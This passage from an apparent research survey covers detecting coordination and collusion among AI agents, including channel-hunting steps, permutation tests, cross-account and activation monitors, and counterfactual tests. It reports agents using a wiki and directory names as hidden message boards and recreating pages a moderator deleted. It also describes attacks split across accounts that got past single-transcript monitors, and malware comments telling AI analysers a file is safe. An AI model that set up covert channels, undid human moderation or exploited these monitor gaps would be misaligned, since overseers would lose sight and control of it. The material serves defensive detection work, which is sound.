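Talos has also released a research tool, CAIRN (Cognitive Artifact Intelligence Research Network). *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) presents it as a way to find, classify and track malware that uses, targets or exploits AI systems. Such malware often contains text that reveals this connection to AI, such as a prompt, a model provider's web address, or a comment telling an AI analysis system that the file is safe.

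CAIRN has up to 24 filters that search for these traces in file metadata, which here includes text already extracted from the file, records of its behaviour in a test environment, and antivirus labels. An analyst therefore does not have to download or run the malware. CAIRN then applies three tiers of rules. The first establishes that AI-related material is present, the second looks for combinations that suggest the malware uses it, and the third matches the file to a known malware family. A graph connects files that share features such as a submitter, a domain or an AI provider.

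The tool works on suspicious files and does not monitor channels between agents, so it would not have suited DseWiki, where the evidence was wiki pages and visitor logs. Its tiers are still a useful model for a channel hunt, because an agent's name on a page is only a first-tier finding. The analyst still needs context, such as evidence that a second agent read the page and acted on it.

### A procedure for hunting unplanned channels

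The steps in the table come from these cases. They have no measured false positive rate, so a match is only a reason to investigate.

| Step | Trace that suggests a channel | Harmless cause of the same trace | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| List shared resources that agents can write to | Agents write to a resource that their task does not require | Developers provided it as a shared workspace | Ask the resource's owner and read the task's settings |
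| Establish the normal volume of writing | A sudden rise, especially on a quiet resource | A data migration or an ordinary spam bot | Compare with scheduled jobs and count the separate runs involved |
| Look for sentences in names and metadata | Folder names or page titles that read like messages | Programmers who use long descriptive names | Find out whether other runs opened or listed the item |
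| Look for sign-offs and replies | Recurring names, and posts that answer earlier posts | Code-review bots and templates that add signatures | Find out whether the second writer had read the first post |
| Watch for content that returns after deletion | The same material under a new name or in a new place | A backup or synchronisation job | Find out what restored it and whether the new copy avoids the deletion |

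Besides messaging tools, the list of resources should cover wikis, code and package repositories, storage services, issue trackers, and any place where a visit leaves a public record, as at Vanderbilt. Some shared spaces will be intentional. Anthropic, for example, gave swarms of agents a shared forum and a code repository and had each swarm build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. The operator would expect those agents to leave notes and store results, and would need to record that the forum was authorised so that nobody wasted time investigating it.

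Write volume is most useful as a signal on a resource that people rarely use. DseWiki went from about two edits a year to an average of nearly 1,900 a day in the week from 16 June, an increase that almost any threshold would catch. In a busy company repository that averaged 50,000 writes a day, with a standard deviation of 5,000, an extra 1,900 would be well within normal variation. The roughly 30 edits on the chemistry wiki, spread over about three months, might not have stood out even on a fairly quiet site. Analysts should therefore also count how many separate runs write to the same page or folder, since a handful of writes from many unrelated runs can be more informative than a large total. Establishing that agents were responding to one another requires a statistical test as well as these counts.

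It is useful to search names separately because many tools examine only the contents of files. According to MindStudio's *OpenAI Agents Built a Secret Message Board to Cheat a Security Test*, OpenAI deleted its agents' internal message board around 4 July, and by 8 July new runs had rebuilt it using directory names as the messages. A search for sentences can also fail when agents exchange data rather than conversation. The compressed college data on DseWiki would not have looked like language, but the pages had nearly identical names ending in "Map0" to "Map3", and pages numbered like that are worth inspecting.

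Copies of one model tend to act alike, so similar wording is weak evidence that one agent is replying to another. The order of events is stronger evidence if the second agent opened the first one's page and then did something it had not done before. On DseWiki, one agent posted a technique, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. An operator could check such a report against the second agent's tool calls, which the outside researchers did not have.

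Content that returns after deletion is most informative when the new copy has been adapted to the deletion. A backup job would normally restore a page under its old name, but the "ZZZ" name made sense only as a response to the moderator's alphabetical order. The return of OpenAI's internal board is harder to interpret. The new agents may have found remnants of the old board or solved the same problem from scratch. In either case, deleting the messages was not enough, because agents could still write somewhere that others would look.

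Investigators should copy a suspected channel, with its edit history and access logs, before anyone cleans it up. DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and the researchers could not recover some of the deleted pages. The operator can then remove the agents' write access or stop the runs. If the channel is on someone else's platform, the operator also needs that platform's help. AISI, for example, worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left and to notify the users they had contacted.

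## Testing statistically whether agents are coordinating

Copies of one model working on the same task may edit the same page within minutes of each other, even if none of them has read what the others wrote. Before calling this coordination, an analyst needs to know how often it would happen without any. Analysts usually compare the data with a null model, which describes what the data would look like if the agents were not coordinating. A large difference shows that the null model is wrong but not why, so the null model has to include the harmless explanations.

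### The permutation test

In a permutation test, the analyst makes the null model by shuffling the data. For edits to a wiki, the steps are:

1. List every pair of edits to the same page within a chosen period, such as 24 hours, without looking at who made them.
2. Count the pairs in which different agents made the two edits.
3. Shuffle the agents' names among all the edits, so that each agent keeps its number of edits but not their places. Count again, and repeat this a few thousand times.
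4. Compare the real count with the shuffled counts.

If the real count is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, different agents edit the same pages close together more often than chance would explain. If it is lower than almost all of them, agents follow up their own edits more often than chance would explain. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null model is right. Analysts usually estimate it as (r + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and r is the number with a result at least as extreme as the real one. With 2,000 shuffles, the estimate cannot fall below 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

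The average result of the shuffling follows from a formula. Suppose agent i made nᵢ of the N edits. After a shuffle, the chance that both edits in a given pair carry that agent's name is nᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/(N(N − 1)). Adding this up over all agents gives the chance of a same-agent pair, so:

expected cross-agent share = 1 − Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/(N(N − 1))

If four agents make five edits each, each agent contributes 5 × 4 = 20 to the sum, which makes 80, and N(N − 1) is 20 × 19 = 380. The expected share is 1 − 80/380, or about 79%. Random labels would give this share on average, so finding different agents behind 79% of nearby pairs is not evidence that they are working together.

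### The test on the DseWiki logs

*Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) applied this test to the public records of DseWiki, the German wiki that agents had used as a message board. The records contain 4,579 pages, 14,591 revisions (saved edits), 19,913 events such as deletions, and 3,103 agent names.

The first attempt seemed to show coordination, with 2,286,667 nearby pairs by different agents and a p-value of about 0.0005. But the code that built the list of pairs had already used the real names to discard every pair in which one agent made both edits. Every pair left was by different agents, and shuffling the names could only turn some of them into same-agent pairs. The real count was therefore bound to exceed the shuffled ones, whatever the agents had done. In the example with four agents, the same mistake would mean comparing 100% with 79%. Murtuza noticed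 the mistake because the count equalled the length of the list.

For the corrected test, Murtuza kept agents with at least five edits and excluded eight very busy pages, leaving 6,467 revisions by 606 agents. Of 27,162 nearby pairs, 24,052 (88.55%) came from different agents.

That share is well below chance. If the 606 agents had been equally active, the formula would give an expected share of 99.85%. Chance would then have produced about 41 same-agent pairs, but the data contain 3,110. The agents were not exactly equally active, but this could explain the gap only if the differences were extreme, for example if a single agent had made about a third of all the edits. The two-sided p-value, which counts extreme results in either direction, was about 0.001, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles allow. The share was below chance whether Murtuza required one, three, five or ten edits per agent.

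Agents therefore tended to make several edits in a row to the same page, for instance while building a long list of links. They may still have been coordinating, because an agent could read another's page and reply on a different one, which would add no pair to the list of pairs. The test could also detect almost no coordination, because the expected share was 99.85%. Even if every nearby pair on a wiki came from different agents, the share would be only 0.15 percentage points above chance.

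The shuffling also scatters each agent's edits over six weeks and thousands of pages, although a real agent working on a timed task makes its edits close together. As a result, almost any group of editors who save their work more than once would look clustered by comparison. A better null model would keep each agent's run of edits intact and move the whole run to a different time. Murtuza suggests using the quadratic assignment procedure, which rearranges the agents in a whole table of relationships at once and so preserves more of the structure in the data.

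A few busy pages can dominate such a test. Including the eight busy pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the cross-agent share to 95.17%. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of edits, so a page with 10 edits in one day has 45 pairs and a page with 1,000 has 499,500. One of the eight was probably the wiki's front page, with 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. Many visitors edit a front page whether or not they are connected, so Murtuza left it out of the permutation test. Murtuza kept it in the other analyses because agents had repeatedly vandalised it and the moderator had restored it at least nine times.

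### Messages, recreated pages and deletions

The permutation test uses only the time, place and author of each edit. To find messages, Murtuza searched 13,692 revisions for words such as "message", "send" and "reply", and found 33. An earlier search that left out 3,175 of these revisions, including those of the front page, had also found 33. The matching count was suspicious because the front page was full of messages. Reading the text showed that the agents used their own terms, including "relay", "cohort" and "urgent", referred to rounds of the task by number, and signed their posts. A search for these terms flagged 4,320 revisions, or 31.6%.

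Murtuza then checked 132 of the flagged revisions, and each contained at least one of the more distinctive terms. This gives some protection against accidental matches, but it doesn't measure how many messages the search missed. Measuring that would require reading a random sample of the 9,372 revisions the search did not flag. If a sample of 300 contained no messages, for example, the true share would probably be below 1%, or fewer than about 94 missed messages. The vocabulary also comes from this one incident and may work badly elsewhere.

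The logs also mark some edits as the first recreation of a deleted page. Murtuza could match 62 of these edits to specific revisions, made by 53 agents. A single account, apparently the moderator's, had made all the deletions. This is good evidence that many agents put back what a human had removed, but weaker evidence that they cooperated, because an agent that followed a link to a missing page might simply have filled it in.

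Murtuza also compared the number of edits to each page in the seven days before and after a deletion. Pages had an average of 0.6 fewer edits afterwards (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷), which Murtuza interprets as a sign that deletion suppressed activity. But the study has no comparison pages. Agents have to edit a page before a moderator can find and delete it, so the week before a deletion will usually contain some activity. Activity on the whole wiki also nearly stopped on 22 June, so edits to pages deleted shortly before then would have fallen anyway. The moderator tended to delete pages in alphabetical order, so pages of the same age and activity later in the alphabet could show what happened without a deletion, as long as the analyst excluded any that agents had named to avoid deletion.

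Murtuza turned the errors in the first analysis into a checklist for similar studies:

| Rule | What happened on the wiki data |
|---|---|
| Build the list of pairs before using agents' names | The first test could only give a "significant" result |
| Test in both directions and report which one the data favour | The real share was below chance |
| Let one action count as several kinds of behaviour | With a single label per edit, four kinds of behaviour had a count of zero |
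| Calculate each signal before removing less active agents | Early filtering hid pages that only occasional visitors had edited |
| Look for places that dominate the statistics, and exclude them only where necessary | Eight pages multiplied the pairs by about 20 |
| Check a sample of every automatic signal by hand | The first word list missed at least 4,000 flagged revisions |
| Inspect matched records when joining files, and specify the time format | Different page names in two files meant that none of 5,217 deletions matched; the correction matched 3,969 |
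| Look at every column before deciding that information is missing | An unused column identified the recreated pages |

The study's weaknesses suggest two more rules: to sample the records that a search did not flag, and to find comparison cases before inferring cause.

### Similarity networks

Agents can coordinate without editing the same page, for example by promoting the same posts. Researchers who study social media look for this kind of coordination by comparing what each account shares. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) lists the posts that each account re-shared, gives less weight to popular posts, measures how similar the lists are, and links the most similar pairs of accounts. For AI agents, the lists could contain websites, files or tool calls.

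Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, weight each item by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used it. Among 100 agents, a website that 90 of them visited has a weight of 0.75, and one that only two visited has a weight of 3.93. They then multiply each item's weight by how often an agent used it, which gives a list of numbers for each agent. The cosine similarity of two lists is 0 if the agents have no items in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.

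The 2020 method keeps the top 0.5% of links. This is a sensible way to choose what to look at first, but it doesn't show coordination, because there is a top 0.5% even when every account acts independently. High similarity can also come from activity alone, because two very active accounts will both share many popular items. Silva and colleagues therefore shuffle items among accounts, approximately preserving how active each account is and how popular each item is, and compare each pair's actual similarity with the shuffled values. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74. The p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair but above 0.9 for the more active pair, whose similarity was lower than most of its shuffled values.

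The best version of the method had a mean AUROC of about 0.75 across nine influence operations. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hostile account above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from nearly 1 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than chance, for an Iranian one. The null model doesn't account for timing or topic, so people with a shared interest can still look coordinated.

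#### How the null model changes the answer

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) compared four null models on 26 known operations. They split the data into 199 datasets by type of action, such as using a hashtag or reposting. Each null model preserved a different part of the accounts' normal timing, and the share of datasets in which the operation should be easy to detect depended on which model they used.

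| What the null model keeps | Datasets in which detection should be easy |
|---|---|
| The overall period in which that type of action occurred | 84% |
| The period in which each account was active | 81% |
| Each account's usual hours of activity | 54% |
| The rise and fall in each item's popularity | 36% |

The last null model can also hide real coordination. If only two accounts share a link, the model estimates the link's normal popularity from their behaviour alone.

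Finding a group of accounts with unusually strong links is not enough either. Under the null model in the last row, 14 datasets had a signal so weak that no method should have detected the operation reliably. All 14 still contained a group that was significantly denser than expected by chance. These groups usually had almost no overlap with the operation, so an analyst who assumed the densest group was the attackers would mostly have accused uninvolved accounts.

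The same study gives formulas for how strong coordination must be before a fast test can detect it. Each pair of agents gets a score of −ln p − 1, where p is the pair's p-value. Independent pairs average zero. A fast test can detect a group of k agents among n once the group's average score exceeds the smaller of √n/(k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1))/(k(k − 1)). For 20 coordinating agents among 1,000, this threshold is about 1.66, or a typical p-value of 0.07 across the group's pairs. For 50 agents it is about 0.58, or a typical p-value of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for independent pairs. A larger group is therefore detectable even when each pair looks only slightly unusual. These figures are approximate because the formulas treat pairs as independent even when they share an agent.

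Combining several types of action should also lower the thresholds, in theory by a factor of √M for M equally informative types. Iannucci and colleagues found a smaller gain in practice, because different members of an operation took part in different types of action.

#### Comparison groups

Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary users can overturn a finding of coordination. An earlier study had reported strategic interaction among influence operations from 13 states. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared these operations with ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. They ran 197 tests and found no significant coordination between any two states. Egypt and the UAE had seemed to be cooperating with Qatar, but the p-values for that link were 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies. Comparison accounts were available for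 only some operations, so cooperation involving the others remains possible.

AI agents produce similar patterns in simulations. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) put 10 campaign agents and 40 agents playing ordinary users on a simulated social network. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. In one condition they knew only this goal, in a second they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly planned together as well.

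| Measure among campaign agents | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links present | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of text | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |

Orlando and colleagues stress that knowing one's teammates worked nearly as well as joint planning. The results for agents that knew only the goal (first column) may matter more to a defender. These agents already reposted far more similar material than ordinary users did, and almost all of the difference in text between agents and users was already present. A monitor that looked for planning messages would have found none. The common goal and similar instructions probably explain much of this, but the agents could also see and repost each other's material, so influence may have contributed.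 The study ran each condition only three times, and its significance tests treat pairs of agents as independent.

### Does the group predict its own future?

Another approach uses information theory to test whether a group's behaviour contains information that no single member's does. Mutual information, measured in bits, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each answer yes or no at random, and their group acts in the next round only if the answers differ. One answer alone gives no information about what the group will do, but both together give one bit, which is enough to predict it. Information available only from the combination is called synergy. Information is redundant if either answer alone provides it, as when the agents always give the same answer.

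In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each chose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not exchange messages or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so to reach most targets some agents have to guess differently from others.

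One of Riedl's measures starts with how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtracts how well each agent's guess predicts it:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, t is the round and I is mutual information. A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive because the sum counts information more than once when several agents share it.

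Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. The first gave agents only the rules and a suggested strategy, the second added personas, and the third added both personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Riedl built one null model by swapping guesses among agents within a round, which breaks up stable roles, and another by disrupting the timing between agents.

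Scores were typically above the shuffled baseline in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, no more than chance would produce. The measure provided evidence about hundreds of groups playing the same game but would have been little use for judging a single group, and an analyst usually has only one.

Another measure, based on pairs of agents, was significant in 32% of groups, but its result also depended on the null model. When Riedl compared the groups with simulated agents that followed the feedback mechanically and ignored each other, only the groups instructed to consider others stood out. When Riedl instead removed a straight-line trend over time, only the groups in the other two conditions stood out. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three conditions, so evidence of synergy does not by itself show that a group has become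 more capable.

These methods are hard to apply to large populations. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) says that the full calculation becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets. Identical agents also produce only redundancy, so a thousand copies that flooded a server at the same moment would be dangerous but would show no synergy. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to rule out shared cues, small samples and autocorrelation (the tendency of a series to resemble its own recent past). They also caution that synergy in observed data doesn't establish cause.

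### Separating shared causes from influence

Agents can behave alike because one influences another, or because the same thing affects them all. Two agents that post in the same minute may be answering each other, or they may run on the same timer, as scheduled agents on Moltbook do.

Researchers met this difficulty earlier in studies of social networks. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that when friends behave alike, observed data generally can't separate their influence on each other from the traits that brought them together, unless researchers make strong assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that friends also tend to share an environment. Both problems are severe when the agents are copies of one model and share a task.

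Different models can also make the same mistakes, so agents from different companies are not independent sources of evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, possibly because of overlapping training data and similar training methods.

Shared causes can even look like a division of labour. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), agents in groups of four each had to decide at random, without communicating, whether to take part in something, with a one-third probability of doing so. When agents using one model, Sol, were numbered 1 to 4, agent 1 took part in 92% of groups, agent 2 in 2%, agent 3 in 100% and agent 4 in 34%. The model was responding to the numbers, but an observer might have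 concluded that agents 1 and 3 had agreed to do the work while agent 2 stayed out.

An analyst can remove the effects of some shared causes statistically. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in financial markets, estimated how each agent responded to observable conditions, then measured whether the parts of their actions that those conditions did not explain were correlated. A security team could adjust for the time of day, the task and the server load in the same way. But two copies of a model may share tendencies that no recorded condition explains, so any remaining correlation does not prove that the agents influenced each other.

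A randomized experiment gives better evidence. For example, an operator could randomly split 200 identical runs into two groups of 100 and let only one group read a page that describes an unusual way of doing the task. If 40 runs with access and 38 without it use the method, the agents are mostly finding it themselves. If the figures are 40 and 5, the page almost certainly influences them. The model, instructions and schedule can't explain the difference because they are the same in both groups.

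Outside investigators usually can't run such an experiment. If they know each agent's model, task and hour of activity, they can instead shuffle names only among agents that match on all three. They can also look for arbitrary details that agents would be unlikely to invent separately, such as an identical misspelling or a random string.

Even good evidence that agents influence each other does not show that they intend to coordinate. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) distinguishes between access to shared information, influence and intent. Its agents worked on their own tasks, and nobody told them that other agents could use the same memory. In one set of tests, agents wrote down their half of a calculation in 48 of 50 cases, and in all 50 they read a value that another agent had written. The study treats this as coordination through a shared medium, but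 its measurements do not establish that the agents meant to coordinate.

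## Detectors that examine many agents together

A statistical test can show that agents influence each other, but a defender still has to find out whether the agents are doing something harmful. Checking each agent separately can miss an attack that is divided into harmless-looking steps, as the GTG-1002 campaign was.

Makins and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that the attack got past monitors that checked one copy of the model at a time, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. As of August 2026, Anderson knew of no monitoring protocol in use that did more than check agents individually.

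### Linking transcripts from different accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor misses when it reads one transcript at a time. They gave a coordinating model difficult cybersecurity exercises and had it pass narrow pieces of each exercise to stronger models that never saw the whole task. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks. It caught nearly all attacks that divided the task within a single conversation.

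They then built a monitor that compares accounts. A standard monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system also converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It adds the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from any account, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. If one request is highly suspicious, or a cluster contains several moderately suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model reads the related transcripts together and decides whether to refuse. Most requests never reach this step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

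| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single transcript | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Single transcript | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 66% | 1.5% |

The single-transcript monitor does much better here than in the first experiment, probably because a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its requests. The cross-account monitor does even better, but Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Even a 1.5% false positive rate is a problem when attacks are rare, because it would mean about 400 wrong refusals among 27,200 harmless conversations.

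Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They sometimes spread an attack over several neighbouring clusters, so the researchers changed the system to check a set of related clusters. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules, because the attackers tried variants of the same jailbreak from several accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. This suggests that the links between accounts provided useful evidence. The method should work less well on a plan whose steps have little in common, because their embeddings may never fall into the same cluster.

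### What each kind of detector reads

Most other detectors start with a known group of agents and look for members working against it. Only those with access to the information a detector needs can use it.

| Detector | Input | Output | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-account monitor | Transcripts from many accounts | Clusters of related requests and a decision on each request | A provider's logs |
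| Conversation classifier | The agents' messages | A suspicion score for each agent or group | The messages |
| Graph detector | Who messages whom, and usually the content | Agents that look abnormal | Messages with senders and recipients |
| Counterfactual test | An agent's actions with and without a certain message | The size of the message's effect | Control runs |
| Internal-activity monitor | Numbers inside the model as it writes | A score for each agent, often combined for the group | Access to the running model |

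### Conversations and message graphs

Mohsin and Rahman tested conversation classifiers on simulated committees. Groups of three to eight agents, all using Qwen3-14B, discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some runs, a hidden subset had instructions to steer the group towards the option the evidence did not support.

The researchers set each detector's threshold so that 1% of harmless discussions would raise an alarm. Before the vote, two text classifiers caught 18% and 20% of the attempts, and two language models acting as judges caught 10% and 25%. The weaker judge was the same model as the agents. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family, because copies of one model may fail together. This comparison fits that advice, but the better judge was also a larger model, which may also explain its higher score.

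In 57% of the attempts, no colluding agent argued publicly for the target option before the vote, which left little for a classifier to find. After the vote, checking whether anyone had chosen that option gave an AUROC of 0.990, and the two judges' scores rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Testing a detector only on finished conversations can therefore greatly overstate how well it would stop a bad decision.

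#### Attackers who cooperate

Another approach is to look for false statements instead of signs of collusion. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on groups of five agents, two of them hostile. The groups answered 400 questions from each of three collections, covering general knowledge, common sense and logic. They discussed each question for three rounds, with the hostile agents arguing for a particular wrong answer, and then voted. The average share of correct answers fell from 36% to 30% when the hostile agents could see each other's latest replies and adapt to them.

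The researchers' defence, STAR, has a language model check every sentence of a reply and assign a confidence to each error it finds. The sum of those confidences is the agent's suspicion score, so two apparent errors with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 give a score of 1.5. If the score passes a threshold, STAR corrects the reply before other agents read it and ignores the agent's final vote.

Luo and colleagues compared STAR with several other defences, including two graph detectors, G-Safeguard and BlindGuard. Both detectors treat agents as points and their communication links as the lines between them, and use machine learning to identify suspicious agents. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the three question collections and three models.

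| Defence | Hostile agents act independently | Hostile agents cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 30% |
| BlindGuard | 56% | 48% |
| G-Safeguard | 57% | 59% |
| STAR | 70% | 70% |

These figures measure how well the group recovered, not how many attackers the defence found. STAR identified more than 70% of the hostile agents in every setting, but that figure does not count honest agents flagged by mistake, and an honest agent that is often wrong could also get a high score. STAR roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to process. It did worse than G-Safeguard on logic questions with GPT-5-Nano and cooperating attackers, where groups answered 41% correctly with STAR and 52% with G-Safeguard. STAR scores each agent separately, so it limits the damage from cooperation without detecting that the attackers are cooperating.

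#### Agents that hide hostile intent

An agent can do harm without saying anything false. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied four kinds of attack in *Who's the Mole?*. The hostile agent kept arguing for a defensible but inferior solution, moved the discussion to a different question, presented invented information as fact, or delayed the group with unnecessary checks. All four disrupted work on six sets of tasks, whether the group had a central coordinator, a hierarchy or no leader.

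STAR might catch the invented information but would probably miss much of the rest. A defender could look for deliberate delay by comparing the time and computation a group uses with the amounts similar tasks usually need.

Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, questions the agents and monitors how they behave in the group. Its questionnaires draw on HEXACO, a model of human personality, and the Reid technique, a method of interrogating suspects. The researchers report high accuracy against their four attacks and two earlier ones. The method requires questioning every agent, which is feasible inside a company's own system but usually impossible on a public website. It also depends on hostile agents giving revealing answers. The researchers used prompts to make their agents hostile, and an agent that acquired a hostile goal another way might answer differently.

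### Testing whether a message changed an action

A counterfactual test compares what an agent did after receiving a message with what it would have done otherwise. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) used such a test to detect cartels in a simulated auction. Agents chose among possible bids, and the researchers told some of them to keep prices down. Cartel members could pass each other internal states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it works, which do not appear in a transcript.

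The monitor learns what harmless exchanges look like and needs no examples of attacks. It has three layers:

1. The first measures how far the transferred numbers are from those in harmless exchanges.
2. The second compares the receiving agent's likely bids with its likely bids in a matched control run, preferably one that blocked the message.
3. The third looks for internal features that are rare or absent in harmless exchanges, which may help an analyst understand the alert.

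An exchange has to pass each layer's threshold before the next layer counts. The second layer's score is:

S₂ = max(0, E_q[a] − E_p[a]) + 5 × D(p‖q)

Here a is the bid, p is the set of bid probabilities with the message, q is the set without it, and E is the average bid under each. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose an agent would bid 100 or 120 credits with equal probability, but after the message bids 100 with 90% probability. The average bid falls from 110 to 102, which adds 8 to the score. The divergence is about 0.37, which adds another 1.8. The divergence term can detect a message that changes the agent's behaviour without lowering its average bid.

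The combined monitor had a mean AUROC of 0.993 when both agents in a pair used the same model and 0.854 when they used different models. Both averages include open collusion in text and collusion through internal states. In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, all using the same small model, the AUROC was at least 0.917.

The larger auctions were an easier test than their size suggests. An auction with 100 bidders has 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs, but the monitor examined at most 20 exchanges, all between scheduled pairs of cartel members. The harmless examples were control runs of the same pairs, so the monitor never had to find a cartel among honest bidders. The lowest figure, 0.917, comes from only eight rows of data.

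The control runs also accounted for most of the detector's accuracy. In the large auctions, the second layer alone had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 in every setting, while the first scored between 0.5 and 0.667. Real attacks do not come with a control run, but an operator may be able to make one by restarting the receiving agent from the same point without the message. The operator could repeat this many times and count the agent's actions without access to the model's internals, but would need the agent's earlier context and a safe copy of its surroundings so that the test did not send real emails or payments.

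### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes and writes text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committee discussions and then applied them to new tasks. In one task, agents playing blackjack exchanged hidden signals. The best way of combining the agents' probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Language models that read only the transcripts could not reliably identify the collusion without examples of the signalling method.

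No way of combining the scores was best on every task, however, and a defender would have to choose one beforehand. One option that Mohsin and Rahman tested compares the average score of a suspected group with the average of everyone else:

S(C) = (mean score in C − mean score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|outside C|)

Suppose five agents have scores of 3.0, 2.8, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The result is about 2.1 if C contains only the first agent, 3.2 for the first two and 2.2 for the first three, so the method flags the first two. For any group size, the highest-scoring agents give the largest result, so a search among 1,000 agents has to check only 999 groups instead of every possible combination. On the committee task, though, using the highest individual score caught 86% of attempts, compared with 76% for this method, at a 1% false positive rate.

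#### An instruction to collude or a decision to do it?

In earlier tests, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe built using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes another detector, which measures how far each agent's activations are from the average for normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of this detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

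The probe that caught 86% of attempts had refusers among its harmless training examples. Its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was processing. Another probe, trained on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen freely whether to join, kept an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction but caught only 45% of attempts as a monitor.

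The activations therefore contain some information about the agent's decision, though these probes relied more on the instruction. Detecting an instruction could help an investigator find hijacked agents, but a defender who has the prompts can often read it directly. Defenders who treated the alarm as evidence of guilt would accuse agents that had refused to take part.

Coordination that nobody requested is harder to detect because there is no instruction to recognise. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents instead of putting it in their prompts, and the probes identified those agents with an AUROC of 0.995. This is encouraging, but the researchers still chose the goal. When Rose and colleagues tried their probes in settings where collusion had emerged without instructions, the probes transferred only partly. Transcripts would not have been a good substitute, since in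 one of those settings the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

#### Who has access to the internals

Only the model's provider, or an organisation that runs a downloadable model itself, can record activations. So companies that buy access to a closed model normally cannot use these detectors, and neither can the platforms where agents from many operators interact.

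A provider can examine only the models it runs, and different models represent information differently. Kaur and colleagues had to fit an adapter to translate between each pair of different models, and the monitor's AUROC was still lower than for pairs of the same model. Monitoring a group of agents from several providers would require those providers to share activations, or at least scores, which could expose private data and details of their models.

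### Group-level signals that nobody has yet validated

An outside platform can more easily look for patterns across agents' messages. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Team Up*, built CAESAR, a team of agents with specialised roles, to study coordinated attacks on 25 security exercises. They suggest four signals that defenders could monitor:

- Otherwise unrelated agents repeatedly refer to the same protected target.
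- Agents in a group without assigned roles gradually specialise.
- Successive messages refine the same hypothesis.
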